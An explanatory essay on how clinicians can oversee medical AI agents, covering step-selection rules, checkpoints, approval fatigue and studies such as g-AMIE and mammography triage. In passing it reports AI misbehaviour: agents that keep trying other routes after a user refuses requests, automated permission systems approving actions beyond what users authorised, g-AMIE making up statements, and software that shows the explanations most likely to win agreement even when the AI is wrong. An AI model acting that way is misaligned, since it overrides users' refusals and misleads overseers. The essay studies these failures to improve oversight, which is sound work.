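A simpler rule shows how this could work for an agent's steps. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it on patients. Show a step if

p × q × L > cost of reading it

where *p* is the chance that the step is wrong, *q* is the chance that the clinician would notice, and *L* is the harm she would avoid by noticing. Harm and reading cost have to be in the same units, which are arbitrary here. Suppose reading a step costs 0.4.

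| Step | p | q | L | p × q × L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-scan measurement | 0.01 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | Show |
| Conflicting medication list | 0.10 | 0.8 | 30 | 2.4 | Show |
| Unit conversion | 0.002 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.18 | Hide |

The medication list scores highest even though an error in it would do less than a third as much harm as an error in either of the other two steps. The heart-scan measurement barely qualifies, and the rule would hide it if its *p* were 0.007. The rule also hides steps that the doctor has little chance of judging, however likely they are to be wrong. Those steps need a different check, such as a recalculation by software or a specialist's opinion.

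The product can't be negative, so the rule assumes that showing a step never does harm beyond the time it takes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives a reason to doubt this. It models a person who has some of the same evidence as an AI but treats the AI's view as independent, and so counts the shared evidence twice. When the overlap is moderate and the AI is weak, the person does better without the AI. A GP who has read the X-ray report could count its evidence twice if the agent then shows her a step based on the same report.

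### Signs that a step may be wrong

The software needs a way to estimate *p*, and disagreement is an obvious clue. It can detect disagreement between data sources fairly easily, for example by comparing two medication lists line by line. When one list is a copy of the other, the comparison won't reveal the errors they share.

Disagreement between agents is a less dependable trigger. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined six systems in which several medical agents discuss a case, using 14,400 runs on test questions. In 98.42% of runs, agents at some point repeated their first opinion instead of going back to the evidence. In 9.33% they left a conflict unresolved, and in 5.11% a wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view. A trigger based only on the final consensus would miss those minority views, so the trigger needs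 to use each agent's opinion from before the discussion.

The researchers found these failures with an automated auditor, which could also serve as a trigger. Medical experts checked 200 instances the auditor had flagged and 200 it hadn't. They rejected 48 of the flags and found six failures the auditor had missed. The paper gives the auditor's sensitivity (the share of real failures it catches) as 0.965, but half the instances in that sample were flagged. When a failure is rare, most runs are unflagged, so even a low miss rate can leave many failures undetected. If the auditor flagged 51 of 1,000 runs for a suppressed minority view, the same rates would mean it caught about 39 real failures and missed about 28, a sensitivity of under 60%.

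A change in the agent's diagnosis can also help identify which steps to show. If the agent favours a clot at step 20 and heart failure at step 30, the doctor may want to see what happened in between. The software has to record a working diagnosis after each step, because the final report may not mention the earlier one. In the audit, agents contradicted themselves between rounds in 18.53% of runs. But checking for changes will flag an agent that corrects a mistake and miss one that settles on the wrong diagnosis at its second step and never reconsiders.

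Selecting steps by low confidence requires a probability for each step, and AMIE's rising confidence did not indicate whether its diagnosis was right. Even a useful uncertainty score may not help if it is in the wrong form. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that receives an image classifier's output and a measure of its uncertainty. The agent interpreted raw scores poorly and made better decisions when the classifier supplied a ready-made, reliable signal. The researchers haven't tested this with clinicians, who may also prefer "poor image, measurement unreliable" to a decimal.

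The system also needs a threshold for how much uncertainty is too much. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) presents HetMedAgent, which refers a case to a clinician when a combined uncertainty score exceeds a threshold and then adjusts the threshold after each referral:

new threshold = old threshold + 0.001 × (1 − 2m)

Here *m* is 1 if the clinician changed the decision and 0 if she accepted it. Each acceptance raises the threshold by 0.001, so the system refers slightly fewer cases, and each change lowers it by the same amount. The threshold is stable only when clinicians change the decision in half of the cases they receive. If they change 20%, it keeps rising, although one referral in five was needed. The formula also treats careful and careless approvals the same. A tired doctor who accepts a hundred cases without checking them raises the threshold by 0.1, so the system refers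 fewer cases to her.

To detect missing data, the software needs a list of what the record should contain for the question at hand. An empty result is easy to detect, but it is harder to detect that the only creatinine result is from last year. If a breathless patient's record omits last week's bed rest, the software will detect the gap only if recent immobility is on the list for breathless patients. If the list is too long, though, nearly every patient's record will lack something and trigger the warning.

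### The harm and the reader

*L* depends on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could undo it, so the software needs a ranking of possible actions by both. A wrong entry in a draft letter is easy to correct, but nobody can take back an injected drug. Not acting can be just as serious, as when a doctor sends home a patient with a clot.

Such a ranking can overlook harmless-looking steps that feed dangerous ones. Fetching a blood result in step 4 does nothing to the patient, but it supplies the kidney estimate used to set the drug doses. The software has to follow each serious action back through the trace and assign a share of its severity to the steps it depends on. In intensive care, where most actions are serious, this trigger could flag almost everything.

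The clinician's experience affects *q*. Horvitz and Barry's fuller version of their method predicts what a particular user would do with each display, so it needs a model of that user. Expert trainers modeled trainees by taking the expert's model of the engine and removing distinctions that trainees don't yet make. Participants in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) similarly wanted explanations that vary with the difficulty of the case and give less experienced doctors more detail, though the benefit is untested. But the selection rule partly favors showing a step to a more experienced doctor, because she is more likely to notice an error. Years in practice are also a crude measure of relevant knowledge, because a senior surgeon may know less about kidney dosing than a junior kidney doctor.

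Reading each step is a greater burden when a clinician is short of time. If the appointment system shows that a GP is running 20 minutes late, the software can give more weight to that burden and show fewer steps. But the agent is no less likely to be wrong that day, so its work is checked least for the patients seen in a hurry.

Kadem and Al-Khazraji (2025), in *Human-Clinical AI Agent Collaboration*, propose measuring workload directly by using a camera to track the clinician's pupils, which widen with mental effort. The agent would give detailed explanations under normal load, but show only the most critical factors and recommended actions under high load. If the measurements suggested that the clinician had stopped engaging, the agent would first emphasise key information, then require an active response, and finally withdraw or call in another person.

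The paper proposes this design but reports no trial of it. Pupils also respond to light and to changes of focus, which researchers can control more easily in a laboratory than on a ward. A wide pupil can't show whether the doctor is struggling with the agent's work or worrying about another patient. Because difficult cases raise workload, the design would hide the most detail when mistakes may be most likely.

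### Why confident errors stay hidden

The rule depends most on *p*, which needs to be *calibrated*. This means that when the software gives steps a 2% chance of being wrong, about 2% of those steps are wrong.

In step 4, the query ran without an error and returned a genuine blood result, so the software might put *p* at 0.001. If *q* is 0.9, because the date is easy to read, and *L* is 100, the product is 0.09 and the rule hides the step. But if such queries actually miss a newer result 5% of the time, the product should be 4.5, higher than anything in the table. The low estimate keeps the step off the screen, so no doctor sees the error that would show the estimate was too low.

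Calibration is hard to check at these levels because errors are so rare. If the 0.002 estimate for unit conversions is right, 1,000 conversions will contain about two errors. Estimates can also become inaccurate when a system moves to new patients or equipment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial of Google's mammography AI at 12 British screening sites, where it ran without affecting care. The new data differed enough that researchers had to reset the AI's threshold.

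Even perfect calibration leaves two problems. Software that gave every step a 2% chance of error would be calibrated if 2% of steps were wrong, but its estimates wouldn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) argues that when two calibrated predictors, such as a doctor and an AI, disagree, their confidence levels don't settle which to follow. Choosing between them requires knowing how often each is right given what the other predicts.

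Small risks also add up across a run. With 35 hidden steps and an independent 0.2% chance of error in each, about 7% of runs will contain at least one hidden error.

### One hidden step per case

A partial remedy is to show the doctor one hidden step per case, chosen at random. If 2% of hidden steps are wrong, she will see one faulty step per 50 cases on average, though there is a 36% chance that any given run of 50 cases will include none. If she notices only half of the faulty steps she sees, she will catch one per 100 cases on average.

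If one of 35 hidden steps is wrong, checking one at random has a 1-in-35 chance of finding it, so the check does little for the current patient. It may not be worth the clinician's time under the selection rule. With a *q* of 0.5 and an *L* of 30, its value is 0.02 × 0.5 × 30 = 0.3, below the reading burden of 0.4.

Spot checks mainly benefit later patients, because the steps sampled are ones the software has rated as safe. Suppose the software estimates that 0.2% of hidden steps contain errors. If that is right, a careful reader should find about one error in 500 checks. If she finds ten, the estimates are badly wrong and need to be corrected. A practice could pool the checks of all its doctors, or have a colleague do them later with the full record open. That colleague would probably notice more than a GP checking between patients.

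A spot check can't find an analysis that the agent never ran. It may also miss an error that came from an earlier step. Someone who spot-checks step 11 will find correct arithmetic, and will discover that the creatinine value came from an old blood test only if they trace it back to its date.

### Selective displays in experiments

Instead of estimating *p*, *q* and *L* separately, researchers can measure whether showing something improves decisions. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, define the value of information for a case as

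value = error rate without the information − error rate with it

This value can be negative, so the method accounts for information that misleads. The paper proves that, when there is a limit on how often the software may show the information, the best policy is to show it in the cases with the highest positive values until the limit is reached.

In practice, the software has to estimate these values from past decisions in which at least two people judged each case, one with the information and one without. Giacchetta and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm from bad estimates. If the software shows information in 10% of cases and its estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points, people's error rate can be at most about 3.2 points higher than if it never showed anything. This limit applies on average, so particular patients could fare much worse.

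In two user studies, people did at least as well when the learned policy chose when to show an AI's prediction as when they chose for themselves. The advantage varied between tasks, possibly because people followed advice less often when it appeared automatically than when they asked for it. Extending the method to an agent would require a lot of data, because each of the forty steps would need decisions from clinicians who had seen it and clinicians who hadn't.

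Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Selective Explanations* (2023), participants who saw selected explanations found the AI more useful, but the task was more mentally demanding and their accuracy didn't change significantly. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) warns against assuming that selective explanations work everywhere. It found that people were less likely to express a preference about them in complex settings such as medical decisions.

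A selection method can also serve the wrong goal. *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (2024) tested software that predicts how a user will respond to each combination of explanations, then shows the combination most likely to lead the user to the AI's decision. In a trading task, users generally did better with this software than when they saw every explanation, but not when the AI was inaccurate. A clinical version would show the doctor the steps most likely to win agreement, even when the agent is wrong.

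*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested selection on doctors. Each doctor diagnosed 30 written cases, choosing from four options. After making a first choice, they saw a simulated AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right about 71% of the time. They then learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

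The researchers then showed some groups an explanation supporting the AI's answer when a doctor's trust was at 4 or below, and showed some groups reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Across these experiments, which also included laypeople answering science questions, each display improved accuracy by roughly 10% to 20% at the moments it targeted. But showing the supporting explanation in every case made the doctors less accurate.

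There were only 20 doctors in each group. The software also relied on the doctors reporting how much they trusted it after every case. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour but couldn't do it accurately enough. A GP is unlikely to rate her trust after each patient and rarely learns the right diagnosis within minutes, so the data this trigger needs isn't currently available.

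### Referral in breast screening

The best evidence for selecting by confidence comes from mammography, where programs sort whole examinations rather than steps. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated the approach on past images. The AI alone had lower sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) than a radiologist, by 2.6 percentage points, and lower specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared), by 2.0 points. When the AI decided only the cases it was confident about and left the rest to the radiologist, sensitivity was 2.6 points higher than the radiologist's alone and specificity was 1.0 point higher.

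*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 examinations read with AI support and 201,079 read without it in routine screening in Germany. The software tagged clearly unsuspicious images as normal. For images it rated highly suspicious, it showed nothing until the radiologist had given an opinion. If the radiologist disagreed and judged the image unsuspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the area.

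The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations, about one in 117. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 of the women in those examinations had cancer, or one for every 11 alerts shown. Radiologists might have found some of these cancers without the alert, because two of them read every examination. After adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the adjustment may not have removed every difference between the groups.

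The software in the study also made confident errors. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 AI-supported examinations that it tagged as normal. They found them only because they still read those images, which a system that hid normal results would not have shown them. The count excludes any cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, used AI risk scores to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that images scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. According to HealthDay (2026), the trial randomised 105,934 women and found 1.55 interval cancers (those that appear between screening rounds) per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 1.76 under standard double reading. The trial concluded that AI-supported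 screening was no worse, so the 12% reduction shouldn't be taken as established. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University notes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of assigning radiologists by risk score.

Mammography is an easier problem than an agent's run because the question is the same every time and developers can test their thresholds on thousands of images with known outcomes. An agent may take a sequence of steps that nobody has seen before.

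### The warning from medication alerts

Hospital prescribing systems already interrupt doctors with a warning whenever the software detects a possible allergy, drug interaction or dosing problem, and doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts.

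Reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of those overrides appropriate, depending on the study, often because the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. But doctors overrode 74.4% to 97.1% of warnings about kidney function, the kind that matters for the breathless woman, and in one study only 12% of those overrides were appropriate. Five of the 23 studies looked for harm, and all five reported more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

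*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* defines *alert fatigue* as a doctor's falling responsiveness to a type of alert after repeated exposure, and warns that it can spread to other types. At two large medical centres, the share of allergy alerts that were overridden rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* describes one explanation, cognitive overload, in which doctors receive too much information in too little time. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes another, in which false alarms make overriding a habit, so doctors dismiss true alarms too.

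Either explanation is a problem for a rule that scores each step separately, because every extra prompt can lower *q* for the rest. Suppose a crowded screen cuts the chance of noticing an error in the medication list from 0.8 to 0.3. The list still qualifies, but its value falls from 2.4 to 0.9. Adding a marginal step like the heart-scan measurement, worth 0.5 against a reading burden of 0.4, could easily lose more value than it adds.

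The software therefore needs a limit on the total number of prompts, as in Giacchetta's method, and the limit should cover the doctor's whole day. At three flagged steps per patient, a GP who sees 25 patients would get 75 prompts a day. The German radiologists saw an alert about once in 117 examinations. They spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations where the software had found something highly suspicious and 16 seconds on those it had tagged as normal.

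## Pausing or correcting the agent during its run

Even a well-chosen step is less useful if the doctor sees it after the agent has built on it. Kuai and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians before designing MDTRoom. One of them, a specialist in laboratory medicine, said of an agent, "I cannot correct it fast enough." By the time she noticed that it had misread a test, it had produced several more suggestions.

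### Four moments to step in

A clinician can approve the agent's plan before it starts, intervene during the run, approve an action just before it takes effect, or review the finished result. In the constructed case, the four moments compare like this:

| Moment | What the GP sees | What an error has cost by then | Waiting it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | The intended steps, without results | Nothing | The agent can't start until she has read the plan |
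| Intervening during the run | The results so far | The steps that have already used the wrong result | One pause for each checkpoint |
| Approving an action | The conclusion and a proposed order or message | Most or all of the run, but no harm to the patient yet | The action waits for her, and so does the patient |
| Reviewing the finished result | The conclusion and anything the agent has already done | The whole run, plus any action that someone now has to undo | None for the agent |

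For an agent that only gives advice, the last two moments are the same, because nothing happens to the patient until the doctor acts. They differ once the agent can order a test or message the patient without the doctor.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes plan approval as a way to replace many small approvals with one. A plan is short and can reveal a missing step, which is hard to notice later. For example, the GP might see that the agent doesn't intend to ask about recent bed rest. But the step "fetch the latest creatinine" would look fine in the plan, and no one would find out that the result was old until the agent ran the query. Agents may also change their plans as results arrive. Vivaldi orders its calculations in rounds, so there is no complete list to approve at the start.

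This agent runs too fast for the GP to correct it in time just by watching. It takes 0.75 seconds per step, so it finishes step 4 after three seconds. If the GP starts reading that step at once and needs 20 seconds, the agent has completed 30 steps by the time she objects. To get her correction in time, the agent has to pause by itself and wait for her response.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out where such checkpoints should go in computer tasks outside medicine. They first watched eight people supervise agents doing jobs such as booking travel and processing invoices. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When a result was wrong, people typically went back through the run to find the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. The researchers built a model of this pattern that places checkpoints to minimise the total expected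 time. In a test with 48 people, the checkpoints cut the time per task by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

This may not carry over to a fast clinical agent. Zhou and colleagues were concerned with tasks that often take 10 to 30 minutes, where starting again is expensive. Repeating the whole constructed run takes 30 seconds. If 55% of runs contain an error and one rerun fixes it, checkpoints can save at most

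0.55 × 30 ≈ 17 seconds

of the agent's time per run on average, which is less than the GP needs to check a single step. For a 20-minute run, the same calculation gives 11 minutes. It leaves out the time she would waste reading conclusions based on a wrong number, so checkpoints are worth somewhat more than this. Still, the better reasons to stop a fast agent are that it is about to do something hard to undo, or that it needs a fact only the doctor or patient knows.

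### What to rerun after a correction

Suppose that at the end of the run the GP notices the old creatinine result and replaces it with last week's. The correction belongs at step 4, where the error began. If she overwrites only the kidney estimate, the old creatinine stays in the run and another step could use it.

The software then has to repeat step 11 and the seven steps that use its estimate, and rewrite the conclusion. With the new query, that makes nine steps, which take about seven seconds. To find the steps that depend on step 11, the software needs a trace that records which results each step used.

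Even a good trace may miss some connections. A language model often reads earlier results along with each new request, so the old value could have influenced a literature search that never formally used it. Repeating everything from step 4 onwards avoids this and takes about 28 seconds, though some lines may change by chance. The full repeat seems worth it for a run this fast, but if an agent takes 20 minutes, the GP might accept repeating only the nine steps, with a warning that the software reused the rest.

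Repeating the old steps may not be enough either, because the agent chose them when the patient's kidney function looked only mildly reduced. A rise in creatinine from 1.1 to 1.9 raises the question of why her kidneys have got worse, which the agent had no reason to consider in its original run. After a correction like this, the agent needs to plan again as well as recalculate.

Actions need separate treatment. The agent can replace a draft prescription, but if the pharmacy already has the order, someone has to cancel it.

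After the rerun, the doctor shouldn't have to compare two summaries line by line to find out what her correction did. The display could show her this:

| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine (corrected by GP) | 1.1, last year | 1.9, last week |
| Kidney estimate | 53 | 28 |
| Drug doses | Calculated for 53 | Recalculated for 28, needs approval |
| Dye for the lung scan | Acceptable | Needs a decision |
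| Heart-strain marker | Supports heart failure | Weaker support |
| Most likely diagnosis | Heart failure | Heart failure, no change |

The last row belongs there even though nothing changed, because without it the GP couldn't tell whether the agent had reconsidered the diagnosis.

MDTRoom does some of this by letting the clinician select the data in question, write an instruction and choose which AI specialists receive it. The specialists' new answers appear as an extra round on the timeline, with the earlier rounds intact, and the screen marks any specialist whose diagnosis changed. Participants found the effect of a correction easier to follow this way than in a plain transcript.

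One of the clinicians interviewed beforehand had asked for this kind of targeting so that she could give a lab result to a single agent. Correcting one agent is suitable when the clinician disagrees with its interpretation. But the correction of a wrong fact has to reach every agent that used it, or the others will continue with the old value.

### Holding back advice until a physician signs

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed test of requiring approval before an agent acts. The agent, g-AMIE, is a version of Google's AMIE with guardrails. It is designed to interview patients without giving individual medical advice, defined as any diagnosis or recommendation specific to that patient. A physician reviews the case afterwards and decides what the patient hears.

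One agent conducts the interview. It takes a general history, asks questions to test its list of possible diagnoses, then summarises the conversation so the patient can correct it. A second agent checks every reply for medical advice before the patient sees it, and can revise a reply up to three times. A third drafts a message to the patient and writes a SOAP note, a standard format covering what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and findings (objective), the assessment and the plan.

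To design the review screen, the researchers interviewed ten outpatient physicians with six to more than 30 years' experience and asked each to sketch an ideal version. All ten wanted the SOAP format, which they knew from their training. They all wanted easy access to the full transcript, so they could follow how the AI reached its conclusions and think of further questions. They also wanted to be able to edit every section of the note.

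The "clinician cockpit" shows the transcript on the left, the editable note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician either approves the message, with or without changes, or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers tested the system with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (who often work under a physician's supervision). Like g-AMIE, the clinicians in both groups (20 in each) had to withhold advice and write the note and message. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians then rated the results.

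| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Warning signs asked about | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
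| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

An automated rater scored the first-ranked diagnoses. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the table as a fair comparison between AI and clinicians, because the clinicians had no training in this unfamiliar way of working. Physicians in particular learn to connect taking a history with making a diagnosis, but here they had to withhold the diagnosis. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

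The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. One reason may be that g-AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with and had less room to improve. The reviewers and the raters may also have disagreed about what a good answer was. The researchers found that reviewers consistently corrected statements g-AMIE had made up, but there is no sign that the review made the diagnoses more accurate overall.

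One of g-AMIE's errors shows why the physicians were right to want the transcript. The system missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore considered gallbladder inflammation less likely. A reviewer who read only the note would think its reasoning made sense, and would need the transcript to discover the missing symptom.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The two figures come from separate studies, and a spoken consultation might be quicker than a typed one, so the saving in a real clinic could be smaller. Physicians took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the human groups' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer. The seven reviewers interviewed afterwards described editing as mentally demanding and wanted more options, such as phoning the patient or ordering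 a test.

This arrangement lets the physician review a case when she has time, but the patient has to wait for an answer. The wait could be dangerous for a woman who may have a blood clot, unless the system alerts someone to urgent cases immediately. Vedadi and colleagues contrast this arrangement with Mo, a medical chat agent from the company Alan. A GP has to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over the conversation. Mo's GP can catch an error sooner, but the service needs enough GPs available to follow every conversation.

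### Who does the checking

Few published systems let anyone intervene during a run. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* gave full credit only to systems where the user can confirm, approve or redirect the agent partway through. Six of its 49 systems (12%) received full credit, one received partial credit, and 42 (86%) received none.

These figures probably make human control look rarer than it is. The definition excludes review after the agent has produced its output, so g-AMIE might not qualify even though a physician approves every message. About half of the 49 systems produce only text, which a doctor can ignore. The papers date from October 2023 to June 2025, so newer products may differ.

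Checkpoints also create work. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany about agents that could run parts of their workflow. Participants expected to save time on documentation and coordination, but to spend some of that time monitoring the agent. One nurse said, "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts." Another expected to find it hard to switch off after work because the system would keep running and might need her attention.

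Physicians and nurses both expected to remain responsible for what an agent did. One physician said doctors would still have to deal with the patient and couldn't just blame the AI. Nurses talked more about the practical side, since they expected to be the ones who noticed a mistake and had to step in. Participants were more willing to delegate scheduling and paperwork than clinical work that involves risk or judgement. They wanted their organisations to specify what an agent may do alone, what needs approval, and when a person must intervene.

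These are mostly expectations from volunteers who had just heard the researchers explain agentic AI. A hospital can't use the interviews to estimate how many hours of checking to plan for. But the g-AMIE reviewers had done such work in a simulation, and they too found it demanding.

### When approval becomes a routine click

One of the German nurses feared "that people stop questioning the system because it usually works". Nobody seems to have measured how often clinicians approve an agent's requests without reading them. The g-AMIE reviewers approved 93.3% of its messages, but not automatically, since in 45% of scenarios they saw a clinically significant reason to edit the message. They were also in a study, with instructions to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Doctors may read less carefully by their hundredth approval of the week, as the high override rates for medication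 alerts suggest.

Most of the evidence on approving agents' actions comes from software. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. Because the study covers only reports of problems, it can't show how often approval fails, but it does suggest that too many prompts can lead people to turn off the safeguard.

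A long record of approvals doesn't prove that users trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep the work moving. This is a problem for systems like HetMedAgent, which refer fewer cases to a clinician after each acceptance. When one practitioner in the study refused several requests, the agent kept trying other approaches, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the refusals still applied. Users have less reason to read approval requests if refusing them has no clear effect.

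The content of the request also matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that a bare "Allow this action?" doesn't tell the user enough to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. In the constructed case, a request to approve a drug dose would look fine unless it also showed the date of the blood test.

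If an agent asks for five approvals per patient and a GP sees 25 patients a day, she gets 125 requests. At 20 seconds each, reading them properly takes about 42 minutes. If 2% are wrong, she will find two or three errors and approve more than 120 requests that were fine, which trains her to approve without reading. With one approval per patient, the reading takes about eight minutes.

To reduce how many actions a person must review, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. This is close to what the German participants asked for. But like any ranking by harm, it can allow steps that look harmless and contribute to dangerous ones.

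Another option is to have a second AI approve the requests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial agents, found that this is often the only alternative to asking the user, and that the user may have little or no control over how the AI reviewer decides. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test with deliberately ambiguous requests in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. An AI reviewer would spare the GP many clicks, but she would probably still be responsible for the actions it approved.

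A hospital could check its own logs for signs that doctors are approving requests out of habit. If a doctor regularly takes one second to approve a request that takes 20 seconds to read, she either already knows the answer or isn't reading the request. A colleague could check a sample of those approvals against the patient records to find out which.

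## How clinicians become passive and what keeps them judging

*Passive review* means approving an agent's output without forming one's own judgement. Conscientious people can slip into it because they have little reason to keep checking an agent that is nearly always right. A doctor who read the first fifty requests carefully may now approve each one in a second.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which is about people who supervise automated industrial plants. Automation takes over the routine work, she argued, and leaves the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. But people can't concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they don't use. The operator therefore has to handle the most difficult situations with the least practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most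 reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

### Why a better agent gets less checking

Suppose the GP's agent reaches a wrong conclusion for one patient in 50. She opens five steps for each patient, which takes 1 minute 40 seconds, and notices half of the wrong conclusions. On average, she catches one error per 100 patients and finds nothing in the other 99 checks. At 25 patients a day, she catches one error every four working days, after 2 hours 47 minutes of checking.

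The clinician cuts back to opening three of the agent's steps, then one, then only those that look odd. Nothing seems to go wrong, because when a missed error harms a patient, she rarely learns which step caused it. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep her in practice, such as judging whether a kidney estimate fits the patient, so even when she opens the step that contains an error, she is less likely to notice it.

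With a better agent, checking pays even less. If one conclusion in 500 is wrong, she catches an error about every 40 working days, after 28 hours of checking. The share of patients affected by an error that nobody catches is

agent's error rate × share of errors the doctor misses

If the agent is wrong for 2% of patients and a clinician misses half of those errors, uncaught errors affect 1% of patients. If a new version is wrong for only 1% but she has stopped checking, uncaught errors still affect 1%, so she has saved time but her patients are no safer.

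The evidence for this sequence is uneven. Experiments show fairly clearly that doctors accept wrong advice. There is much less evidence that months of use reduce their attention or skill, and none of it comes from studies of agents.

### A false label and 223 physicians

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors notice from their patients' outcomes that a system is often wrong. They ran two online experiments, with 105 physicians in one and 118 in the other. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

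The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
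|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | High sensitivity | 89.3% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works | Low sensitivity | 55.7% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug does nothing | High sensitivity | 78.3% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug does nothing | Low sensitivity | 36.8% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when prescribing and still believed them after 60 patients. Their choices hid part of the evidence. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients did without the drug. But this can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, they treated about 11 of the "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated, enough for a reasonable comparison, and they still rated a useless drug 47 out of 100.

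Some physicians may have misunderstood the rating and reported how often patients recovered after the drug instead of how much the drug helped. The two "high sensitivity" averages are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. But that misunderstanding wouldn't explain why physicians rated the same drug about 20 points lower for the other label.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels could have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and they are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, and many probably assumed it had. The experiments also had no group with labels from a human expert, so the results can't show that physicians trusted the labels because they came from an AI.

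Each experiment took a single session, so neither can show skill loss. They do suggest that a doctor could work with a faulty system for some time without learning that it is faulty. This AI gave physicians only a label. An agent has the advantage that a physician who doubts its conclusion can inspect the steps behind it.

### Faulty advice from a language model

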